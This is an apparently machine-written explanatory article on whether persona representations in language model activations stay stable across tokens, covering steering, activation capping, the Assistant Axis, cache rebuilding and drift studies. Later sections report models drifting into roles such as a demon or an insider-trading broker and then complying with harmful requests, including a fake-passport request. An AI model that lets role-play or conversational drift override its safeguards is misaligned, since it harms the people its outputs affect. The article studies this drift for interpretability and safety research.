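# Stability of persona representations across token positions in language model activations

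## What persona directions are and how a model processes tokens

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and the text usually reads as if a particular character wrote it. By default that character is a helpful assistant, but with the right prompt, or after enough conversation, the same model will write as a pirate or a demon. A persona is a recognisable character, with fairly consistent traits and values, that a model's output expresses. Researchers have found directions in the internal activity of several models that track the persona, and pushing the activity along such a direction changes the persona. It is less clear whether the activity stays level from one piece of text to the next or whether the model recomputes it each time.

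*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times it was asked who it was, after a long conversation had drawn it into talking about its own experience. Suppose a model has played this ghost for ten turns and the user types another question. What makes the model's next word come from the ghost rather than the default assistant? Part of the answer is probably that the ghost's earlier lines are still in the transcript, but that doesn't explain what the model does with those lines, or when.

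### Tokens, layers and attention

Models process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. A chat reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages and the replies so far, with markers in between. Each token has a position in the sequence, and the model computes a separate set of activations at each position. An activation here is a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers.

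The first vector at a position encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through the model's layers, of which Qwen 3 32B has 64. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the token's original encoding plus everything that earlier layers have added, a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This kind of persistence applies only across the layers at a single position. The next token starts from its own encoding, with none of the previous token's sum in it.

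Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. For every token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of each token up to and including the current one, and gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in the query. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to average the value vectors. It then applies a linear transformation to this average and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. How much of an earlier token's value reaches a later token therefore depends on the earlier token's key and the later token's query.

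Later tokens cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so serving software computes these once and stores them in the key-value cache. In *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, Bari, Hegde and de Veciana (2025) divide the work on a request into two phases. During prefill, the text already exists, and the model computes keys and values for all of its tokens in parallel. During generation, which they call the decode phase, the model produces one token at a time and adds each new token's keys and values to the cache. The layers carry out the same computation in both phases, so if a researcher pastes in a finished ghost conversation, prefill fills the cache much as if the model had written the ghost's lines itself.

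The model then turns the final vector at the last position in the sequence into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

### Directions and projections

A 64-layer model processing a 1,000-token conversation produces 64,000 residual-stream vectors, counting one per layer at each token position. Persona researchers interpret these vectors by measuring how far each one extends along a chosen direction.

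In a toy example, a model's activations have two entries instead of thousands. Researchers collect replies in which the model answers as the default assistant, average the activations, and get (7, 6). They do the same for replies in which it plays other roles and get (4, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points from the other roles towards the default assistant.

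The projection of an activation h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩, is a single number that measures how far h extends in the direction of v. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The assistant mean has a projection of 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9, and the role mean has a projection of 4. A new activation h = (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so it is further from the assistant along v than the average role is. The quite different activation (−2, 4) also has a projection of 2, because the projection leaves out everything at right angles to v, which in a real model is thousands of dimensions.

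Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, write the standard recipe, for each layer ℓ, as

v⁽ℓ⁾ = E₊[h̄⁽ℓ⁾] − E₋[h̄⁽ℓ⁾]

where h̄⁽ℓ⁾ is the mean activation over all the tokens of one answer, E₊ is the average over answers that show the behaviour, and E₋ is the average over answers that do not. The inner mean matters for the question of steadiness. A direction built this way describes whole answers, and nothing in the recipe requires any single token to look like the average. Other work keeps positions apart: *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a version that computes a separate difference for every layer and token position and then selects one of them.

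Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that each correspond to a single trait, such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make up facts. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) derives each vector from the difference in activations between responses that show the trait and responses that do not, and reports that adding the vector to the activations while the model runs brings out the trait.

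The Assistant Axis is the persona direction that runs from the average of many roles a model plays to its default assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted this direction from three open-weight models and found that pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities.

### Steering and capping

Pushing of this kind goes by the name of steering. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with

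h + αv

where α sets the strength and its sign sets which way the push goes. With a v of length 1, steering at α = 3 raises every projection by exactly 3, whatever it was before.

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, intervenes only when the projection falls outside a limit τ:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

For h = (2, 1) from above, with a projection of 2 and a limit of 5, the difference ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −3. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3v means adding 3v. The activation becomes (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is exactly 5, and its component at right angles to v is unchanged. An activation with a projection of 6.8 is already above the limit, so the min term is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Despite its name, this version sets a minimum projection; replacing min with max sets a maximum instead. The formula also requires v to have length 1. If the raw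 difference (3, 4) were used in place of v, with τ rescaled to match, the correction would be twenty-five times too large.

Steering and capping treat variation between tokens differently. Suppose three successive tokens have projections of 2, 6.8 and 4. Steering at α = 3 adds 3 to each, giving 5, 9.8 and 7, so the differences between tokens stay the same. Capping at 5 raises the two projections below 5 to 5 and leaves the other unchanged, giving 5, 6.8 and 5.

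### Four things that "stable" can mean

A claim that a persona representation is stable could mean that researchers would extract the same direction v late in a conversation as at the start. It could also mean that the projection onto v stays about the same at every token, or that steering by adding 3v has the same effect at token 3,000 as at token 30. Or it could be about behaviour, meaning that the model keeps sounding like the ghost. These claims are easy to confuse, and none of them guarantees the others.

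The clearest example of a direction that keeps working on some questions while failing on others concerns factuality rather than personas. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. Over a conversation about the model's own consciousness, the direction still separated true and false answers to general science questions. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the order reversed, and true answers fell on the side that had marked false ones. They also report that steering along one direction can have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation. A researcher who tested the direction only on general questions would have missed both findings.

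A model's character can change completely while its projection stays the same, because the change may be perpendicular to the direction. In the two-dimensional example, the activation could move from (2, 1) to (−2, 4) without changing the projection. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they prompted Qwen 3 32B to play different roles and then made harmful requests. The angel and demon roles were at a similar distance from the assistant along the axis, but the model complied more often as the demon.

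*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which follows persona vectors through a model's written reasoning, measures the steadiness of a projection by its standard deviation across generated tokens. Averaging over a reply would hide this variation. Readings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and of 1, 9, 1, 9 both average 5, but their standard deviations are 0 and 4.

Steering can have a consistent effect even when the model's projection onto the direction changes. In a hypothetical case, adding 3v might make a model somewhat more assistant-like by the same amount at turn one and turn ten, even though its unsteered projection had dropped from 9 to 4 and its behaviour had drifted. Experiments also show that a direction can be good for detecting a concept but have the opposite of the expected effect when used for steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026)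 reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that separate texts with a given concept from texts without it very well, but suppress the concept when added. The reversal held on aggregate across inputs, in three models and for five concepts. Accurate detection along a direction therefore does not show whether adding it will strengthen or suppress the concept, let alone whether steering will work equally well later in a conversation.

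Finally, a model's behaviour can stay consistent while its projection onto a persona direction varies. Beckmann and Butlin point to conversations in which a model claims to be conscious and stays in that character throughout, although its activations fluctuate within a range from token to token. They therefore argue that a persona corresponds to a region of activation space rather than a point.

Whether a persona seems consistent also depends on which behaviour one checks. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, in sessions where the software had stopped re-sending the system prompt that defined Paul. Some of these agents lost the persona, then went back to chatting normally after the user contradicted them. Only 1 of 18 still answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, although the persona would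 have seemed stable to someone reading the ordinary conversation. All 17 agents that had kept the prompt answered as Paul.

### Three candidate answers

One possible answer to the question about the ghost is that the activity stays steady. The projection would then sit near the ghost's level at every token, even in the user's messages and at commas. Since each position starts from its own token's encoding, something, presumably attention, would have to write that level in again every time. A plot of the projection would be roughly flat, and a probe (a simple classifier or direction fitted to read a property from activations) trained at one position should work at the others. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the emotional equivalent, a state that stays active at all of a character's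 tokens, and did not find convincing evidence of one. This is only mild evidence against a steady persona, because emotions may well come and go more than personas do.

Alternatively, the model may re-derive the activity from the text, inferring from the transcript who is speaking wherever the persona matters. Only the text would then have to persist. Changing the text should change the persona, while changing stored activations under the same text should do little. Fraile Navarro's sessions show how much wording can matter. With the system prompt removed but the history intact, a single automated check-in was enough to produce a failure in 10 out of 10 sessions, while there were no failures in 20 sessions after a persona-rich conversation with a human. But every one of these manipulations changed the text and the stored activations together, so the results are consistent with re-derivation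 but don't rule out other explanations.

The remaining explanation is that the model retrieves the persona from stored activations. It would compute the ghost persona at earlier tokens and store the result in their keys and values, and later tokens would retrieve it through attention. The projection could then drop during the user's message and return when the reply begins. Testing this requires changing the cache while keeping the text the same. Beckmann and Butlin did this in a small experiment, which shifted the model's answers back towards the assistant persona.

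Re-derivation and retrieval both rely on cached keys and values, because a model has no other access to earlier words. In re-derivation, the cache supplies information about the words, and the model works out the character again at the later token, whereas in retrieval the cache supplies the character already worked out. The text route is influence that runs through the words already written, and the cache route is influence that runs through stored activations with the words held fixed. A model could use both, perhaps at different layers. Even a perfectly flat projection would not show which routes the model uses, since either could restore the same level at each new token.

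## What the transformer design allows to pass from token to token

Only experiments can show which route a model uses, but the order in which a transformer does its computations already rules some possibilities out. Write h(t, ℓ) for the residual-stream vector at token position t after layer ℓ, and h(t, 0) for the token's original encoding. Layer ℓ + 1 computes its queries, keys and values from the vectors that layer ℓ left behind, so

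h(t, ℓ + 1) = F(h(1, ℓ), h(2, ℓ), …, h(t, ℓ))

where F stands for everything that layer ℓ + 1 does. The formula contains nothing that layer ℓ + 1 itself produced at an earlier position. The top layer is a special case. As *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) points out, there is no further layer to turn its output into keys and values, so the cache never holds the last and most processed vector of any token.

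### A four-layer example

Suppose a model with four layers reads three tokens, A, B and C, and a researcher adds 3v to the vector at A after layer 2. The text stays the same. These are the vectors that can change:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 4 | changes | changes | changes |
| After layer 3 | changes | changes | changes |
| After layer 2 | steered here | same | same |
| After layer 1 | same | same | same |
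| Token encoding | same | same | same |

Layer 3 computes A's key and value from the steered vector. B and C attend to that key and value in layer 3, so their vectors can change from layer 3 onward, though perhaps very little. B's vector after layer 2 stays the same because it depends only on A's and B's vectors after layer 1, before the steering. In the cache, A's keys and values change for layers 3 and 4 but not for layers 1 and 2.

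If the text stays fixed, a change made after layer ℓ at one token can reach later tokens only in the layers above ℓ. In any standard transformer, a researcher who steers after layer 32, holds the text fixed and measures the projection onto a persona direction after layer 32 at later tokens will therefore find no change. That null result is not evidence about whether the persona persists. If the model is writing freely and the projection at layer 32 shifts after the steering stops, the shift must have come through the words.

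### Copying and relaying

Now suppose the ghost persona first appears in A's vector after layer 2. B and C can both get it from A in layer 3. C could also get it from B, but only in layer 4, because B doesn't have it until after layer 3. A fourth token that depended on C would then need a fifth layer, which the model doesn't have. Each handover takes at least one layer, so in Qwen 3 32B, a chain in which every token updates the previous token's result would run out of layers after 64 tokens, or a few sentences.

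This rules out one version of the idea that the persona stays steady, in which each token passes its projection after layer 2 to the same layer of the next token. If that projection is constant across tokens, it must come from information in lower layers. That information could be about the words, or about a persona that the model had already computed in those layers at earlier tokens.

In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) describe how the limit affects a state that the model keeps updating: "with each update, that information has to go up one layer." They trained small models to work out where an agent ends up on a grid after 100 random moves and turns. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy. Their Feedback Transformer, which merges all of a token's layers into one memory vector that every layer of later tokens can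 read, reached 100%. On simple programs with three variables, the standard transformer scored 33.7% and the Feedback Transformer scored 99.1%. Doubling the standard model from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give the example of a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first interpreted this as a river bank, then said that he would very likely find an ATM there. In their schematic explanation, the model settles on the river-bank meaning in the sixth layer, so the first five layers of every later token can't use it. They note that newer models make this mistake much less often. Similarly, if a model worked out a persona only in its middle layers, the lower layers of the next token couldn't use it, though they could still use any words that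 reveal the persona.

Personas may not need a chain of updates. Mozer and colleagues contrast such chains with the "latch" problem, in which a model has to retain one early piece of information over a long gap. This used to be difficult for recurrent networks, but a transformer can attend directly to the early token. A system prompt instructing the model to be a ghost seems much more like a latch than a random walk. Even gradual drift might not need a chain, because one attention head can average over many earlier tokens in a single layer. Some updates that seem sequential also have shortcuts. For example, a model can determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones by combining neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes about ten layers for 1,000 tokens. The layer limit would matter only if each token's persona depended on the previous token's persona in a way that has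 no shortcut, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

Some other architectures don't have this limit. In *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026), each layer computes its stored keys and values from its own output rather than its input, so B could read A's layer-2 result while in layer 2. With 300 million parameters, a six-layer version predicted text slightly better than a standard 24-layer transformer (a loss of 2.86 against 2.892). State-space models also carry information forward within a layer. Every deduction here would need changes to apply to these architectures.

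### The way back to the bottom layer

In a standard transformer, information from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the text the model generates. Once the software picks the token after C, that token's encoding enters the first layer at the next position, and every layer there can use it. If steering at A changes which token the model writes after C, all four layers at the new position can differ, including the two that the steering could not affect while the text was fixed.

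With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this path carries at most about 17 bits per token, whereas the vector behind each token has thousands of entries. A whole reply can still convey much more. Once a model has written "I am a ghost", its persona is available to the lowest layers at every later position. Mozer and colleagues describe written-out reasoning similarly, as a way to turn a deep representation into tokens that the model can process again from the first layer.

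### Rebuilding the cache

Software often discards a cache and recomputes it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, this is standard practice when a conversation moves to another server, because transferring the cache would take more resources. The formula for h(t, ℓ + 1) shows why the new cache should match the old one. When the formula is applied repeatedly, starting from the token encodings, every vector depends only on the weights and the tokens up to that position, no matter who wrote them.

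The caches from prefill and generation don't match exactly, because computers round. Adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum, and prefill and generation use different orders. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) compared the two caches on 200 science questions, in a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, the median difference between the caches was about 1.2% of their size. The next token was always the same, but 166 of the 200 continuations eventually diverged, typically after 88 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the difference fell to 0.0004% and no continuation diverged. Lorup also swapped the caches in cases where the continuations had diverged. Each continuation followed the cache it was given, in all 24 cases in one version of the model and all 43 in another.

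Rebuilding the cache can therefore change the wording of a long reply, but it doesn't necessarily change anything systematic. Lorup's model answered 93 questions correctly from the original cache and 95 from the rebuilt one. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) likewise found that rebuilding often altered estimates of how much a single token had contributed to an answer, but with an average bias near zero. However, *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached generation with recomputing everything at each step in three small models, and found that the cached version was more accurate in eight of nine conditions. An experiment that relies on rebuilding therefore needs a control in which the model was never steered.

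Rebuilding the cache from the transcript erases deliberate changes to it, which matters much more than rounding differences. Prefill starts from the tokens, and the tokens contain no record of a steering vector. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that edits the stored keys and values once, after prefill, and later tokens read the edited version. If the server then rebuilt the cache from the transcript, the edit would be lost except for its effect on the text the model had written in the meantime.

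Rebuilding the key-value cache also loses information when the software has removed part of the text. In *MEMENTO* (2026), models summarise a block of their reasoning and then stop attending to the block itself. The summary's keys and values were computed while the block was still visible, so they carry information that the summary's words do not. Removing this extra information lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. A persona set up in text that has since been removed could survive in the same way until someone rebuilds the cache.

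### The rebuild test

This suggests a way to separate the text route from the cache route. A researcher could steer the model towards a persona while it writes a few replies, stop steering, and ask it a question using the original cache. The researcher could then rebuild the cache from the same tokens without steering and ask the question again. Suppose the model calls itself a ghost 60% of the time with the original cache, 45% with the rebuilt one, and 5% in a conversation that was never steered. The words would then account for 40 percentage points and the stored activations for another 15.

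In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran this test on seven open-weight models, though for valence (how good or bad a state is) rather than personas. They built a direction much like a persona vector, using short first-person passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. In each session, the model wrote six short passages about being in each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They steered the model along this direction only during the turns about one zone. They then switched the steering off, asked the model which zone it would continue in, and compared the probabilities of the two names.

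In 300 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, both the words and the stored activations affected the model's preference. More positive steering made the model favour the steered zone even with a rebuilt cache, so the words alone had an effect. The preference generally rose more steeply with the original cache. However, a steered model had written the words in this version, and the stored activations might have mattered only in combination with them. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second version, with 160 sessions, in which the model wrote everything without steering and they steered it only while it processed the finished text to build the cache. The effect was about the same size, and steering in random directions had a much smaller effect. Since they steered at the middle of the model's 64 layers, the effect must have travelled through keys and values in roughly the upper half.

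This is good evidence that stored activations can influence later behaviour when the words are identical, but it is weaker evidence about personas. Berg and Kaiser found a robust cache effect in five of the seven models, but not in Gemma 3 27B or in Qwen 3 32B, the model from the ghost example. When they also asked which zone the model would avoid and combined the answers, the valence direction had a stronger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models, but in Qwen 3 32B this came entirely from the new question. It also isn't clear that the stored trace has anything to do with who is speaking. When the passages described a visit by someone called Maya instead of by the model, steering them moved the model's own choice about as much, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The model therefore seems to have stored something about the zone. Testing for a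 persona effect would require a question about the speaker, for example steering along the Assistant Axis and then asking the model who it is.

The test would also help explain why brief steering can have lasting effects. Zhu and Zhu (2026) found in *One Token Can Be Enough* that steering over a short span at the start of a reply, sometimes just one token, often keeps much of the effect of steering the whole reply. They mention both the altered activations and the words that follow as possible carriers of the effect. If the effect disappeared after a rebuild, the altered activations would have to be carrying it.

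### The dispute over continuity

Philosophers have debated the same connections to decide whether anything in a conversation with a language model lasts long enough to count as one individual. Jonathan Birch (2025) thinks nothing does. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch holds that successive forward passes (runs through the layers, each producing one token) share only the transcript and the weights, and that this is too little to support a lasting mind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, another reply to Birch, quotes the term "persisting interlocutor illusion" for the mistake of believing otherwise.

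Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries far more than the transcript could. They count the links in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads shared among a larger number of query heads. When the model processes token 101, it can draw on 100 earlier positions, so there are 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. The arithmetic is right and gives about 8.2 million numbers in the value vectors alone. But Beckmann and Butlin also call the links "independent", which goes too far because all the keys and values at one position come from successive versions of the same residual stream. Also, a head's attention weights add up to one, so the average link passes on only about 1% of its value vector.

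A more basic problem with using the count against Birch is that, without steering or edits, the weights and the transcript determine the whole cache, apart from rounding. A hundred tokens contain at most about 1,700 bits, and the 8.2 million numbers cannot add any information to that. Beckmann and Butlin more or less grant this when they say that a rebuilt cache recreates the same states. The cache stores work the model has already done, so the model can retrieve a persona instead of re-deriving it. Whether that amounts to psychological continuity is a philosophical question.

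In one example, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ...", and its line ended in "rabbit". A feature (a meaningful direction in the activations) for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The stored activations therefore contained the plan before the word appeared in the text, and the plan was available to later tokens in the layers above. If the same model recomputed those activations from the text, it should recover the plan. A different model that took over after the second line's opening words, "His hunger", would have to compute its own activations and might plan for "habit" instead. Likewise, a persona could survive a change of model only through the text.

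The rabbit example shows that attention can carry a plan across one line of verse, but not that it carries a character across ten turns. To carry a character that far, some of the 64,000 links would have to contain information about the persona, later tokens would have to read it, and the model's behaviour would have to depend on it. The number of links doesn't establish any of this and may tell us little about it. Berg and Kaiser found that the steered cache had hardly any effect on the choices of the base version of OLMo-2-32B, even though that version has the same layers and heads as the finished model. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, a later stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Beckmann and Butlin's evidence on personas comes from two small experiments, one that measures projections at single tokens and one that edits the cache.

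## Measurements averaged over whole replies

Most measurements of persona directions are coarser than those in these two experiments. Researchers average a model's activations over every token of a reply and project the average onto a direction, which gives one number per reply. These measurements exist for thousands of conversations in several models, so they are good evidence of how a persona changes from one reply to the next, but they can't show what happens at single tokens. Even between replies, it is hard to tell whether a model carries forward its position on the direction or recomputes it each time.

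### Building a persona vector

Anthropic demonstrated its method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method starts with the name of a trait, such as evil, and a short description. An automated pipeline generates system prompts that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used this protocol with 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 replies per trait. A second language model then scores each reply from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) kept only replies that scored at least 50 on both. The vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, which the standard recipe averages over reply tokens.

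Both the scoring and the averaging treat a reply as a unit. If an evil reply is polite for three sentences and cruel in the fourth, the judge may well accept it as evil, and each polite token then counts as much in the average as each cruel one.

The vectors come from replies that already show a trait, yet adding them to the activations causes the trait. Anthropic discusses this puzzle and suspects that the method works because personas are "latent factors that persist for many tokens", so that recent expression of a persona predicts its expression in the near future. Averages over whole replies can't settle whether personas persist in this way.

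Steering is also a loose test of whether two directions are the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3 7B at many points during its pretraining. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 means identical directions and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model towards the same traits. A direction could presumably also change a lot during a conversation without a steering test revealing it.

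### Predicting a reply before it begins

Anthropic also tested whether the vectors could predict a reply. The researchers paired questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured activity along the persona vector before the model had written anything. Activity along the evil vector was higher before evil replies. A direction computed by averaging over reply tokens therefore also carries information about the reply at positions in the prompt.

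How useful this result is for monitoring a persona depends on whether the variation comes from differences between system prompts or between replies to the same prompt. Suppose three system prompts discourage, permit and encourage evil, with projections around 1, 5 and 9 and replies that score around 10, 50 and 90 for evil. Pooling all the replies would give a correlation close to 1 even if the projection had no relation to the score among replies to the same prompt. The correlation would show that the projection varies with the instruction. To detect a persona that drifts while the system prompt stays the same, the projection would also have to track differences between replies to one prompt, which is a much harder test.

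*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an interface that uses a similar measurement to give users an idea of how their chatbot will behave. It projects the activation at the last token of a custom system prompt onto persona vectors. The regression behind the resulting scores compares them with the trait level each prompt specified. It therefore checks whether the model's activations reflect the instruction, but the replies could still turn out differently.

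### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used a similar procedure on a larger scale. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they compiled 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. They combined these prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 replies per role from each of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model was fully playing the role, partly playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for full and partial performances separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten replies, which left between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

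For the default assistant, the researchers collected another 1,200 replies to the same questions, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". To get the Assistant Axis, they subtracted a role average that included only the full performances. They computed the axis at every layer but took most readings at the middle layer, although capping worked best at somewhat later layers.

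Lu and colleagues also found a similar direction without singling out the assistant in advance. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors. At the middle layer, the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis in all three models. The default assistant was close to one end of this component and nearer the middle of the others. So the role vectors seem to differ mainly in how assistant-like the character is, at least for this list of roles.

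The components of this persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations from 18,777 ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think that much of the rest reflects content and syntax. Content shouldn't distort the axis much, because every role answered the same questions, so differences in subject matter largely cancel in the subtraction. But content can distort the results when someone uses the axis to compare conversations about different subjects.

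Another of their checks suggests that averages over replies depend heavily on the text. They ran replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version, which has had no training as an assistant. The first three components in the base model had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the chat model. The base model did not write these replies, so much of what an average records would probably appear in any similar model that processes the same text. A low projection may mean that the model is "in" another persona, or only that it has processed a reply that sounds like one.

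### The drift study

Lu and colleagues then measured how the projection changes over a conversation in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. They wrote five user characters for each domain, and a language model generated 20 topics for each character, giving 100 conversations per domain. One of the therapy users, for example, was a perfectionist graduate student who wanted to understand why minor feedback from an adviser felt paralysing. Another language model played the user for up to 15 turns, while the model under study had no system prompt. The researchers used three different models as the user and checked that the transcripts read naturally.

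The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but generally stayed in the assistant's usual range. The projection ended up much lower in therapy and philosophy conversations. This contrast held for all three models, whichever model played the user. Philosophy moved Llama further than therapy did, and Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users had asked for particular creative voices.

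The study is good evidence that a model's average position depends on the kind of conversation, but it is less clear how much of the contrast is drift. When Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the first principal component, some of the therapy and philosophy conversations started low instead of declining. Replies about grief also contain different words from replies about Python, and the projection may reflect some of that difference even if the character is the same.

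The curves average over conversations as well as tokens. Each point averages all the conversations that lasted until that turn, provided there were at least ten. If the projection fell abruptly from 9 to 4 in ten conversations, one at each of ten consecutive turns, the average would decline steadily by 0.5 per turn. To find out whether personas change gradually or abruptly, one would have to look at the individual conversations.

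The persona's stability in coding conversations may not extend to much longer ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long coding-agent sessions across 23 models from ten organisations. The drift was mostly in how the models described their identity and in their register, and a single reminder largely restored the usual assistant style. These results measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the projection onto the Assistant Axis also fell, but they suggest that 15 turns of coding help are too few to show that the persona is stable.

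Drift doesn't require a distressed or insistent user either. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. From a shared starting point, the replies of different models moved into separate regions, even when neither copy had a side to defend. They measured this with text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise the text's meaning, rather than with the models' activations. Still, if the text of a conversation tends towards a model's characteristic style, an average of activations over reply tokens will tend to follow it.

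### Does the latest message set the position?

Lu and colleagues also asked what moves a model along the axis. They embedded about 15,000 user messages for each model and used ridge regression to predict the projection of the reply that followed. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only about 10% of the variance in its change from the previous reply. Projections tended to be high after requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits. They tended to be low after emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience was like.

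From this, Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message rather than on the model's previous position. If so, this would be evidence against a persona that persists by itself and for one that the model works out again for each reply. They note in parentheses that the user's message itself depends on the context of the conversation. This caveat is important because each simulated user had one topic for the whole conversation and was instructed to continue with something related to it when a line of discussion ended.

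Two hypothetical models illustrate the problem. The first sets its level from the first message, at 8 for coding and 4 for therapy, and keeps it there whatever the topic of later messages. The second uses the same two values but resets its level with each new message. In both models, the replies alternate between one point above the level and one point below it.

| | Coding throughout | Therapy throughout | Therapy, then a coding question |
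|---|---|---|---|
| First message sets the level | 9, 7, 9, 7 | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 5, 3, 5, 3 |
| Latest message sets the level | 9, 7, 9, 7 | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 5, 3, 5, 7 |

A researcher can tell the models apart only from the last column, where the topic changes. In the first two columns, the topic of the latest message accounts for 80% of the variance in position in both models (the difference between topics contributes 4 of a total variance of 5). It accounts for none of the variance in the changes, which are −2, +2 and −2 in either kind of conversation. The real data show much the same pattern, and the first model produces it without responding to the latest message at all.

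The low figure for changes suggests that the messages stayed on topic. If the latest message set the position and successive messages were unrelated, the change between two replies would depend equally on the latest message and the one before it. The latest message alone should then explain about half as much of the variance in changes as it does of the variance in position, or between 0.27 and 0.39. The actual figure was 0.10, so most of what the embeddings predict must be something that successive messages share, such as the topic. If each of the three simulated users held all 400 conversations, the 15,000 messages also come from only 1,200 conversations per model, so they are far from independent.

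These results don't show that the position persists, because the regression is compatible with both explanations. Researchers could make the regression more informative by adding the previous reply's projection as a predictor alongside the latest message. It would be better still to send the same message after different conversations and compare the replies.

Lu and colleagues' experiment with roles such as angel and demon comes close to the second design. In the first turn, Qwen 3 32B and the other models took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. The second turn was one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The latest message can't explain this, because the requests were the same for every role. However, the role instruction was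 still in the context, so the models could have worked out the role again from it. Lu and colleagues also measured whether the second reply was harmful, rather than its projection onto the axis.

One of their case studies does include changes of topic. A user told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection dropped. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, it returned to the assistant's range. The model had consistently supplied unethical information before that, but it then refused a request for a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts. The rises and falls suggest that the latest message matters a great deal. But the return took several messages, and the model still complied half the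 time, which suggests that the earlier turns had some influence too. This is a single conversation, and an explanation of research methods would probably score as more assistant-like whoever gave it.

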